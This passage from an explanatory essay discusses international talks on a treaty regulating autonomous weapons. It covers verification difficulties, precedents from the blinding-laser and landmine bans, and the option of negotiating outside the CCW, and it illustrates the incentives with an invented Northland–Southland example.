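The previous conference, in December 2021, ended in much the same way. Human Rights Watch reported at the time that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for preventing negotiations, and that states agreed to spend ten days in 2022 considering "possible measures". The 2026 mandate is better, because it names an instrument as the goal and sets a date for deciding on its form. Support has also grown a great deal, though the available counts measure slightly different demands. Bode and Huelss counted 22 countries that wanted a ban in 2017, Human Rights Watch counted 40 that wanted new law in 2021, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that backed a treaty in 2026, according to Anews. Under a consensus rule, however, the number of supporters matters much less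 than who the opponents are, and three of the four states that blocked negotiations in 2021 opposed them again.

### Whether a treaty would work better

A treaty could fix some weaknesses in existing duties by settling which attacks need a human decision, prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and giving victims a legal claim. It would be harder to change than a Pentagon directive, which a deputy secretary can rewrite. It could also help with the rivalry between Northland and Southland, since each state will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will.

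That confidence would depend largely on verification, which is difficult for these weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't see whether a drone waits for approval, because that may depend on a software setting that a technician could change in an hour. The capability-based definition at least prevents a state from citing the setting to argue that a drone falls outside the definition, but inspectors would still need access to the software to establish what the drone can do. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

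An older proposal would instead check how armies use the weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggested that armies keep tamper-proof records of each attack and who authorised it. An international body could later ask for the record of a suspicious strike, and the army wouldn't have to reveal its software or plans beforehand. But a record can show that somebody pressed a button without showing that they understood what they were approving, and a state that had broken the treaty could refuse to hand it over. Such records might reduce Northland's estimate of the chance that Southland will cheat from one half to one quarter. In the invented example, that would be enough if loosening meant losing 2 points, but not if it meant losing only 1.2.

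Some arms treaties have held without much verification. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since. China once cited that ban as a model for autonomous weapons. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they already rely on drones for a large share of the killing in Ukraine. The ban on weapons that hunt people is probably more like the laser ban for now, because few armies seem to depend on such weapons yet, but the similarity will weaken each year that armies spend developing them.

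If the CCW can't agree, the states that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere. Canada led a separate process that produced the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Norway led one that produced the treaty banning cluster munitions. In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly supported a resolution calling for negotiations, so many states would take part. No single government could block the text, which would allow stronger rules. But the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, so the treaty wouldn't bind them.

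The mine treaty shows what such an agreement can achieve and how it can fail. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and even the United States, which never joined, restricted its use of mines for a time. Russia also never joined. After it invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided that they needed mines again, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. In terms of the table, they withdrew to avoid the outcome marked 1, in which a state keeps control while its neighbour loosens it.

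A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same test in the first serious war between a member and a non-member. It could still be useful before then. If the treaty banned production and transfer, companies in member states could not legally build a drone that hunts people, even for export. A member's army would also have to consider whether it could fight beside an ally that used one. These constraints would not stop an armed group from buying cheap parts and writing the software itself.
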